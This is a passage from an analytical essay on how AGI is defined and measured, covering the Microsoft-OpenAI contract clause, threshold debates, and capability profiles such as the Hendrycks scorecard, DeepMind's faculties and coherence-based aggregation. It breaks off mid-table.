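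On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Two months later they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

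The April announcement never mentions AGI, so at first the end of the clause could only be inferred. Willison inferred it the same day, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* draws the same conclusion from the wording. In September, Brockman confirmed that the clause had ended and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler quotes.

OpenAI and Microsoft had commercial reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the episode doesn't prove that an AGI threshold is unworkable. Still, the two companies, with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, tried a definition based on work, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates.

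The courts haven't supplied a definition either. Musk's case depended on OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that "this isn't a technical case". She treated it as a dispute about broken promises, The Information reports, so jurors heard little about what AGI is.

### The argument for a threshold

The argument for a threshold starts with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a regulator lets a company release a system or whether a licence continues. Such decisions need a line between the two outcomes. Some effects of AI might also appear only once a system has all the abilities they require, which would give people a natural place to draw that line.

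Many decisions are yes or no, but some that seem to be can be made gradually. A revenue share can shrink over time, and a government can expand retraining as jobs disappear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that policymakers adjust workforce policy in response to observed job losses and changes in productivity, and keep investing in innovation regardless of when they expect AGI to arrive.

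A yes-or-no decision needs a threshold, but that threshold doesn't have to be AGI. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money if a disaster occurs, and The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes how these bonds have moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. In biotech mergers, an extra payment may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. For AI, the forecasting study suggests that planners should rethink their assumptions when systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when systems automate more than half of AI research. A limit on a specific dangerous ability works in the same way. The need for thresholds therefore supports having many, each suited to one decision, and AGI is only one candidate.

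Gradual improvement in one ability can make a system suddenly useful. Suppose a job requires five abilities, and a system succeeds only if all five work. If four each work 99% of the time and the fifth works 10% of the time, the system finishes the job about 10% of the time. Raising the fifth to 99% raises the success rate to about 95%. An employer who had found the system useless would then find it very useful.

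Different jobs need different abilities, so one job might become automatable two years after another. Across thousands of jobs, these jumps could add up to a fairly smooth rise in automation. According to 吴, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that people won't find a turning point even afterwards.

A jump in one kind of work could still matter a great deal if that work were AI research. Systems that could do all of it might speed up the development of their successors, and according to the forecasting study, the automation of AI research is the most relevant early sign of a sudden change. This is a strong reason to watch for a threshold in AI research but a weaker reason to watch for AGI, because a system could automate AI research while being unable to drive a lorry or comfort a patient.

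So the argument justifies a threshold for AGI only where breadth itself matters. The original clause may have been such a case. If the worry was that one company might own a machine capable of most of the world's work, it was reasonable to define AGI by that capability, though the definition was hard to apply.

### Vagueness and moving goalposts

Defenders of a threshold can answer the objection that "AGI" is too vague for a sharp line by pointing out that "adult" is vague too. People mature gradually, but many countries legally treat them as adults from their eighteenth birthday, and this mostly works. A vague word can have clear cases at both ends, and a legislature can choose a line between them.

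The reply shows that vagueness alone isn't enough to reject a threshold. But age has advantages that AGI lacks. A birth certificate easily settles someone's age, age is a tolerable guide to maturity, and the people who set the voting age aren't trying to get a particular result for one teenager. AI has no equivalent of a birth certificate, and under the original clause, OpenAI wrote the definition of AGI, decided whether it had met it, and stood to benefit if it decided that it had.

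Aguilera Briones proposes a framework for judging definitions of AGI that takes such conflicts of interest into account. It scores how fit a definition is to settle public disputes, using five criteria, then adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that verdict, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise the definition. A definition is less suitable as a public standard if the company that wrote it profits from it, though that doesn't make the definition wrong. By this audit, the October 2025 panel was a clear improvement, because it separated the party making the claim from the people verifying it. Aguilera Briones also argues that governments need to be able to challenge and revise definitions they adopt from AI companies.

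A second objection is that sceptics keep raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. After Deep Blue won at chess, and again after AlphaGo won at Go, some people briefly thought that general intelligence must be close, then decided that the games hadn't required it. Researchers should change a test if a machine can pass it without the ability it was supposed to measure. The change is an excuse only when the sole reason for it is that a machine passed.

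Companies can also change the threshold. Within about ten days around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, three OpenAI executives gave different answers about whether the company had reached AGI. 虎嗅 reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was 80% of the way there. Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but, Fried reports, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. AGI Society found that neither Brockman's statement nor a similar one by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

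Without a stated threshold, nobody can check whether the 80% figure was right or what it was a percentage of. 虎嗅 concludes that the disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, since a real crossing would end the argument. That doesn't follow, because people can keep disagreeing about a vague threshold long after something has crossed it. It would be better to publish the threshold before the test, along with the conditions under which it may change.

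### "The Relativity of AGI"

A more mathematical objection is that no threshold for AGI can hold for all tasks in all circumstances. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until somebody specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of computing, memory, data, time and tools. In symbols, the claim is

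AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where A is the system, T the family of tasks, μ their distribution, Π the measure of performance and B the budget. One measure of generality is then the average score on tasks drawn from μ. A stricter one is the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small share of the tasks.

Suppose a system scores 0.95 on every office task and 0.30 on every physical task:

| Mix of tasks | Average score | Score reached on at least 90% of tasks |
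|---|---|---|
| 90% office, 10% physical | 0.885 | 0.95 |
| 50% office, 50% physical | 0.625 | 0.30 |

With a cut-off of 0.8 on either measure, the same system counts as an AGI for the first mix but not for the second.

Majumdar convincingly concludes that generality depends on the distribution of tasks. This fits with Chollet's view that researchers must state the scope of a measure, and with Leike and Hutter's proof that changing the weights on environments can reverse a ranking. But a relative measure need not be arbitrary. A car's speed is also relative, and speed limits work because everybody measures it against the road. OpenAI's charter uses paid work as its distribution, which is sensible for somebody who wants to know about jobs.

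Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from counting as an AGI, if the change moves weight onto a "cliff set", a group of tasks on which the system does very badly. But if "small" means that only a small share of the tasks changes, the average can't fall far. In the first row of the table, at least 8.5% of the tasks would have to change before the average dropped from 0.885 to 0.8, so a tiny change could disqualify only a system already very close to the threshold.

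If "small" means that every task may change slightly, the danger is greater. A system might solve a set of problems and then fail most of them after somebody rewords each one. Researchers have to test a real system to find out whether its performance drops this sharply so close to ordinary tasks. The mathematics shows that such drops are possible, which is a good reason to include reworded tasks in any test for AGI.

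Another result shows that skill can't transfer without limit between families of tasks when resources are finite. This counts against a machine that could learn anything from almost nothing, but none of the four thresholds above requires such a machine.

The last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, even if the system runs the procedure on itself. The reasoning is like that of Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, which shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single program can correctly identify which ones do in every case. The theorem applies even to whether a program always adds a column of numbers correctly, yet engineers can prove that a particular adding program does. Likewise, an examiner can license a pilot after a finite number of tests, with some chance of error. The result rules out a perfect, universal test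 for AGI, but a regulator or a contract could use a test of one system at a stated level of confidence.

Majumdar is more critical of "human-level intelligence", dismissing it as a sociological comparison because people differ so much and are good at only some kinds of task. This is a fair objection to using the phrase in a theorem, but an employer choosing between a machine and a person wants this kind of comparison, and can make it precise by naming the person and the job.

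### The claim that AI has already reached human level

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. The claim is most plausible if "human-level" means the level of an individual person. We call ordinary people generally intelligent although none of them can do most jobs, so it would be odd to require a machine to do everything that people can do collectively. The claim is less plausible if the standard includes what a person could learn to do, because an office worker can retrain as a nurse.

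Aguilera Briones replied to a general version of this claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on required capabilities, psychologists' tests or efficient learning did not. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers. A sixth position, that AGI is not a useful yes-or-no category, ruled out any verdict.

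The claim is appealing partly because it combines a strict phrase with a lenient test. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the standard of "a well-educated adult", but they require a system to match such a person across all ten abilities they list. Under the claim, matching one on "many" tasks is enough. Somebody could therefore accept every score that its supporters cite and still reject the conclusion.

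Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the verdicts may already be out of date because they rely on sources from 2024 and 2025. For example, the case against the claim on efficient learning drew on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles. GPT-6 Astra has since scored close to the maximum on a newer version of the test in one set-up. Aguilera Briones expects the dispute to continue despite such results, because the rival definitions measure different things and reflect different views about which achievements matter.

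## AGI as a profile of abilities

Researchers can describe what an AI system is able to do without agreeing where AGI begins. Morris and colleagues published a grid of levels in 2023. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues published a scorecard of ten abilities based on CHC theory from psychology. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different set of ten in 2026.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues sort systems by performance and by generality. "Narrow" systems do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general" ones do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These are some of their examples from 2023:

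| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
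| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

In a later version, Morris and colleagues renamed level 4 "Exceptional".

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI.

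The rating depends on what "most" means, and Morris and colleagues don't settle this. In one place they would accept a system that passes the majority of a future set of tests, while in another they expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100%. A system that is Competent at 70 tasks out of 100 and Emerging at the other 30 would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but an Emerging AGI if it means at least 90%. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether any, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

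One advantage of several levels is that people can disagree about the word "AGI" and still agree on how to rate a system. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Virtuoso level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs, and Morris and colleagues place that claim at the Emerging level. Someone who accepts the charter's definition and someone who agrees with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could therefore give ChatGPT the same rating.

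A level is still a summary, so two Competent AGIs could have quite different strengths. Morris and colleagues want developers to publish each model's mixture of levels, partly for safety. A system that became very good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning might be dangerous, and its overall level wouldn't show that imbalance.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy, or how much people leave to a system, separately from performance and generality. Their autonomy scale runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can choose lower ones. A very capable system used only to check grammar would be a tool on this scale, and it would keep its AGI level because that level depends on what the system could do rather than how people use it. The charter's definition is less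 clear about this case because it requires "highly autonomous" systems.

### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the grid a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees and is not binary. The grid does lose information here. It puts the chess program Stockfish in the same box as AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose six levels instead:

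- G.0: no ability to perform a task in any domain
- G.1: mastery of one task, such as a single game
- G.2: mastery of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: success in several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic
- G.4: success in the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: the entire range of human cognitive tasks

Stockfish would be at G.1 and AlphaZero at G.2.

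The objection applies to the grid's two columns but not to the definition behind them, since a range of tasks can have any breadth. Morris and colleagues could have replaced the columns with a percentage, such as "Competent at 62% of tasks".

The six levels also mix breadth with skill, which makes some systems hard to place. The ChatGPT of 2023 could attempt almost any subject but had mastered few. It might belong at G.4 for breadth but much lower for skill.

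Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as one of four dimensions of an "agentic profile". The others are autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. They point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and environment people give it, so a profile describes a model in a particular set-up.

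### Ten abilities from psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues give these full profiles of GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, with up to 10 points for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
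| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, including 13 in reasoning and mathematics and 10 in seeing and hearing. Neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories, such as the name of someone introduced the day before. Both scored 4 out of 6 for fluently producing ideas and words from stored knowledge, but 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up facts.

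Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into narrower ones and give points for reaching set standards. To earn credit for common sense, a system must score above 85% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and above 80% on a test of everyday morality. There is no partial credit, so a system that scored 84% on the first and 95% on the second would earn nothing. For science, a system gets one point for a top mark in a physics, chemistry or biology exam for American school pupils and a second point for a top mark in another of these subjects, but no more for the third.

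Inductive reasoning is worth four points. The researchers test it with two private versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, one in words and one in pictures. In each format, a model earns one point for reaching the 50th percentile of people, or two for reaching the 90th. GPT-5 got two of the four points. It may have reached the 50th percentile in both formats, or the 90th in one and fallen below the 50th in the other.

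This profile is therefore made of many small thresholds, so a change in score can be much larger or smaller than the change in ability. A system that improved from the 10th percentile to the 49th on Raven's puzzles would gain no points, while one that went from the 89th to the 90th in one format would gain a point.

The standards are also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile, which only about one in ten people in the comparison group can reach. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test. A person could therefore score below 100% and still be as able as most educated people.

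Some parts of the scorecard rely on example questions and a grader's judgement rather than a fixed test. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to produce their own estimates. Their paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it is a better guide to the method than to what current systems can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile as well as the total, because a total can hide a serious weakness. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. For example, developers can make up for missing long-term memory by putting a whole set of documents into the model's input each time. This takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails on work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. But on a job that takes an afternoon,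 the user may never notice that the ability is missing.

### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting distraction. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

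They propose measuring a system in three stages:

1. Give the system a broad range of tasks for every faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and report how uncertain that figure is.

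Uncertainty matters here because an AI system can give very different answers to the same task. One run might put it at the 60th percentile and another at the 45th.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. Few people would be above the median on all ten. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about the usual figure for human mental tests, and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would be. If the faculties were uncorrelated, it would be one in 1,024. A system that met this standard would have a more even profile than most people.

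The framework and the scorecard treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose a system's parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They admit that this can change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a history test, its score measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

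Their paper shows profiles only for three imaginary systems. They thought existing public tests were too likely to have leaked into training data, and that good tests were especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They were working with academics to produce private tests. Researchers can't use the framework to measure how close any system is to AGI until they have those tests and results from people who have taken them.

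### Are the abilities discovered or chosen?

The two lists of ten overlap, but they divide the mind in different places. This is a rough match:

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation |
| Mathematics | Memory, reasoning, problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, executive functions, social cognition |
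| Working memory | Attention, memory |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning, memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Visual processing | Perception, generation |
| Auditory processing | Perception, generation |
| Speed | No faculty |
| No separate ability | Metacognition |

Speed accounts for a tenth of the points on the scorecard. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. They would still measure it for every faculty, since a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

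The scorecard has no separate category for metacognition, and it spreads social skills across several abilities. Understanding what another person believes is worth two points under reasoning, and recognising facial expressions falls under vision. A system with very poor social skills could therefore score quite well. DeepMind lists social cognition as a separate faculty, so the same weakness would be obvious there.

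These choices can change the result. Hendrycks and colleagues count three kinds of memory among their ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored 8 out of 30 on them. If they had counted memory as one ability and averaged the three scores, GPT-5's total would have been about 65% instead of 57%.

The lists differ partly because they are based on different evidence. CHC theory comes mainly from factor analysis, which detects abilities only where people differ in them, as they do in speed. Burnell and colleagues also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients with brain damage. Such damage can remove one ability and leave others intact, which shows that the ability is separate even if healthy people hardly differ in it.

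Researchers discover some of the structure of an ability profile and choose the rest. They have found, for example, that people's vocabulary scores correlate more strongly with their other verbal scores than with their mental rotation scores. But they choose whom to test, which tests to give, how finely to divide the results, and what to leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body.

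This doesn't make the lists arbitrary, since both include reasoning, memory and perception, and a system that couldn't retain anything new would do badly on either. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and expect to revise it. But whether a system has "eight of the ten abilities needed for AGI" would depend as much on the list as on the system.

### Does a test mean the same thing for a machine?

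Psychologists who want to compare two groups on a test first check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same level of an ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. In a simple model,

score = a + b × ability + error,

and the values of a and b have to be the same in both groups. If they differ, equal scores may reflect unequal abilities.

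Take digit span, a common test of working memory. An examiner reads out a series of digits, and the person repeats them in order. Most adults can manage about seven. Suppose that for people the equation is

digits = 7 + 1.5 × W,

leaving out error, where W is working memory in standard deviations above the average. Someone who repeats ten digits then has a W of 2, which is very good. That person will probably also do well at other tasks that require holding things in mind, such as mental arithmetic.

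When a language model takes the test as text, the digits stay in its input while it answers, so it can copy them. If it repeats 1,000 digits correctly, the equation gives it a working memory 662 standard deviations above the human average. This result is absurd because the equation describes people who have to hold the digits in their heads. The model does outperform everyone at repeating digits, but that doesn't mean it is better than everyone at the other things that digit span predicts in people.

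The GPT-4 profile contains a real example of this. Hendrycks and colleagues test working memory for text with short tasks, such as repeating a mixed list of words and numbers. GPT-4 got full marks on these tasks and no marks for working memory in sound or images. But they attribute GPT-4's poor proofreading partly to imprecise working memory, so full marks on the short tasks evidently didn't guarantee the kind of working memory that proofreading needs.

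Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people's scores on reasoning tests strongly predict their scores on other mental tests, but say this need not hold for AI systems. They therefore give reasoning the same 10 points as every other ability.

A defender of profiles can reply that a test may still directly measure what a system can do. If a user needs a system to repeat a long serial number, it doesn't matter whether the system remembers the number or copies it. Burnell and colleagues take this approach, scoring what a system achieves and not how. This is a good reply, but it means that a high score is evidence only about tasks like the ones in the test. Anyone drawing wider conclusions, as psychologists do with people, has to show that the score also predicts machines' performance on other tasks.

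### Human abilities and human tests

A profile based on human abilities may miss what is unusual about machines. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems can already perceive with lidar, which measures distances using laser light, and produce images directly. Language models also take in text directly, whereas people need a sense such as sight or, for braille, touch. Burnell and colleagues decided that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who read it on a page.

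Whether this is a fault depends on what the profile is for. Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, so human abilities are a sensible place to start. They are a worse guide to everything a machine might do, including dangerous things that people can't do. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might decode people's thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, but the scorecard would give it no extra points for either ability.

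Construct validity is also a problem, because a system might pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, give the example of psychologists' tests of whether someone can work out what another person believes. These tests are usually short, and many have probably ended up in training data. A model could pass by matching a question to a similar one it had seen, then fail in a real conversation.

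Developers of profiles can reduce this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and adding similar ones that the system hasn't seen, and they usually treat a pass on a public dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues would use private tasks in several formats, so that a system couldn't succeed by learning the quirks of one format. Private tests are harder for outsiders to criticise, so an independent check matters. These precautions don't show that a test measures the right ability, but they remove one common way of passing without that ability.

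### Do profiles predict performance at work?

A good profile should help predict how a system will do on an untested task. Prunty and colleagues compare this with the high jump. An athlete's 85% success rate is little use without the heights attempted. If we know the athlete can reliably clear two metres but no more, we can predict that they will fail at three.

In August 2026 they published a method for estimating such heights for AI systems. They began with 18 abilities and about 20,000 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much of each ability each question required, from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed, then merged the other 16 into eight dimensions by grouping abilities that the same questions tended to require. Those groupings partly reflect the choice of questions, so a different set might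 have produced different dimensions.

The method estimates a system's level in each ability from the questions it gets right and wrong. For every ability a question needs, the method subtracts the question's demand from the system's level to get a margin. Suppose a system has a level of 4 in language and 2 in planning, and a question requires 2 in language and 3 in planning. The margins are +2 and −1. If we leave out a constant in the formula, averaging the margins would give a 62% chance of a correct answer, and using only the weaker one would give 27%. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule in between that puts more weight on weaknesses, which gives 41%.

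They profiled three Google models and three OpenAI models. These are the averages across the six:

| Dimension | Correct answers on questions that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts (semantic memory) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Combining and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 56.0% | 3.23 |
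| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that the systems are strong in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. But the percentages are much closer together than the estimated levels, largely because nearly every question requires several abilities at once. The differences between the estimated levels therefore depend heavily on the raters and the formula.

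Comparing scores across different abilities is risky because each ability has its own scale. A demand of 4 for working memory isn't necessarily as hard to meet as a demand of 4 for understanding other minds. It is safer to compare systems on the same ability. In planning, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

Prunty and colleagues used questionnaires from 410 people in six kinds of job to find out which abilities matter at work. Each person picked their five most important work activities from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most. The researchers combined these points with the systems' profiles to get a suitability score for each system on each activity.

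Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second throughout. Someone choosing the best of the six systems would have learned little more from the profiles than from a single ranking. This was partly because people in all kinds of work valued much the same abilities, such as planning, language and knowledge, and partly because the systems' profiles had similar shapes. The lower rankings varied more, with GPT-4o mini rising to third for building rapport. Profiles are most useful for choosing between systems when each is better at different things, and the top systems in this group differed little in that way.

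The study didn't test whether the scores predicted how well the systems did real work. The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they already knew, and its estimates of the systems' relative strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true values. But they had simulated the systems with the same formula they used to analyse them, so the test shows that the method can recover a profile if the formula is right. It doesn't show whether real AI systems follow the formula.

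The suitability scores also can't show how likely a system is to succeed, because the workers rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the job required. For instance, language may be the most important ability for answering routine customer emails, even though the emails need only simple language. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which tasks to try AI systems on first. Those trials could provide the missing evidence if employers recorded whether systems with higher scores did the work better.

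## Turning a profile into a verdict

A profile becomes a threshold definition once somebody adds a cut-off and a rule for combining the scores. GPT-5, for example, scored 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent of the available points on the ten abilities in the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Whether GPT-5 is at least halfway to AGI depends on how its scores are combined. With a cut-off of 50, it passes if the scores are averaged, because its average is 57. It fails if every ability has to reach 50, because its lowest score, for storing long-term memories, is 0.

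### Averages and minimums

For two abilities, the space of abilities is a square, with one score along the bottom and the other up the side. The rule and the cut-off together define a boundary through it.

Suppose the cut-off is 60. Under an average, the boundary is a straight line from the point (100, 20) to the point (20, 100), and a system can make up for each point it lacks in one ability with an extra point in the other. Under a minimum, systems pass only in the corner where both scores are at least 60, and extra strength in one ability doesn't help. The geometric mean, which for two abilities is the square root of their product, has a curved boundary between these. Here are three invented systems:

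| | First ability | Second ability | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 95 | 30 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 30 |
| Uneven | 80 | 50 | 65 | 63.2 | 50 |
| Even | 65 | 62 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 62 |

All three pass on the average, but the lopsided system fails on the geometric mean, and only the even one passes on the minimum.

The choice of rule matters more as the number of abilities grows. If ten scores were unrelated and each was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, about 14% of systems would average at least 60, but only about one in 10,000 would score at least 60 on all ten.

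An average also needs weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. If GPT-5's five strongest abilities counted for 15% each and the other five for 5%, its average would be 70.5. If those weights were swapped, it would be 43.5.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind favour something close to judging a system by its lowest score. They argue that a system that lags behind people on even one of the ten faculties they list would clearly lack the generality of human intelligence. They describe two possible cut-offs, the human median on all ten faculties and the 99th percentile on all ten, but don't call either of them AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten, they would want to look further before drawing conclusions, because no sample of people includes the full range of human ability.

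Measurement error is a bigger problem for a minimum than for an average. Suppose a system is truly at the 55th percentile on all ten faculties, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of five percentile points. The chance that all ten estimates are above the median is only about 18%, while the chance that their average is above 50 is more than 99%. A minimum rule therefore needs very precise tests or an allowance for near misses.

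### A separate gate for each ability

The cut-off need not be the same for every ability. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes levels of "Autonomous AI" from 0 to 4, with level 4 labelled AGI. Tasks fall into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use. To reach a level, a system has to clear that level's gate in every family:

score in family *f* ≥ gate for family *f* at that level.

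It also has to still pass the gates when testers make controlled changes to the tests. Chojecki treats the list of scores as the main result and a single total as optional.

A system's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. This makes it hard to pass by preparing for one test. But a new set of tests can lower a system's score and never raise it, so an unchanged system could lose its AGI status because somebody wrote a harder test. Anyone using this scheme in a contract would need to agree on the tests in advance.

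An earlier paper gives actual numbers. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, sets these default gates, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Level 3, "Baby AGI" | Level 4, "Full AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Use of tools | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Improving itself | 0.40 | 0.60 |
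| Coordinating with others | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Accurate beliefs about the world | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Work done per dollar | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A tenth score, for controlling a robot body, is optional. Level 4 has further conditions, including that the system keep working without human repairs as its software environment changes.

The same paper combines the scores into an index, a weighted geometric mean, which can rank systems in the opposite order from the gates. A system that scores 0.95 on everything in the table except improving itself, where it scores 0.35, misses the level 3 gate for that ability, so it can be at level 2 at most. With Chojecki's default weights, and leaving out the optional score, its index is about 0.81. A system that only just clears every level 4 gate has an index of about 0.79. The index therefore ranks the first system slightly higher, even though the gates place it at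 least two levels lower.

Gates show exactly why a system failed, and people can argue about each one separately. They also require many decisions, with 18 numbers in the table alone. Setting the self-improvement gate at 0.35 in both columns would move the lopsided system from level 2 to level 4, based on scores alone.

### Fourati's coherence measure

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (October 2025), Fourati criticised the scorecard's use of an average, arguing that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential area.

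Chojecki, by contrast, calls the same scorecard "non-compensatory in spirit". Both descriptions are right, because they apply to different parts of the scale. No ability can score above 100%, so a system can average 100% only by scoring 100% on everything. Hendrycks and colleagues place AGI at 100%, where requiring that average is the same as requiring that minimum on every ability. A system with no memory could reach 90% but could never count as an AGI. Fourati's objection therefore applies to scores below 100% and to anyone who reads 57% as "57% of the way there".

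Fourati's alternative uses the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula would involve dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and if p kept falling the result would approach the minimum.

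Fourati's coherence score is the average height of the curve as p goes from −1 to 1 (the area under the curve divided by its width), rather than the height at a single value of p. GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58%. The 58% comes from an earlier version of GPT-5's profile. With the 57% profile, the coherence score is about 23%.

A zero causes trouble here. If any ability scores 0, the generalized mean is 0 for every p of 0 or below. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny floor of 0.0001%. These are the results for the 57% profile with that floor and with a floor of 1%:

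| | Floor of 0.0001% | Floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 57 | 57 |
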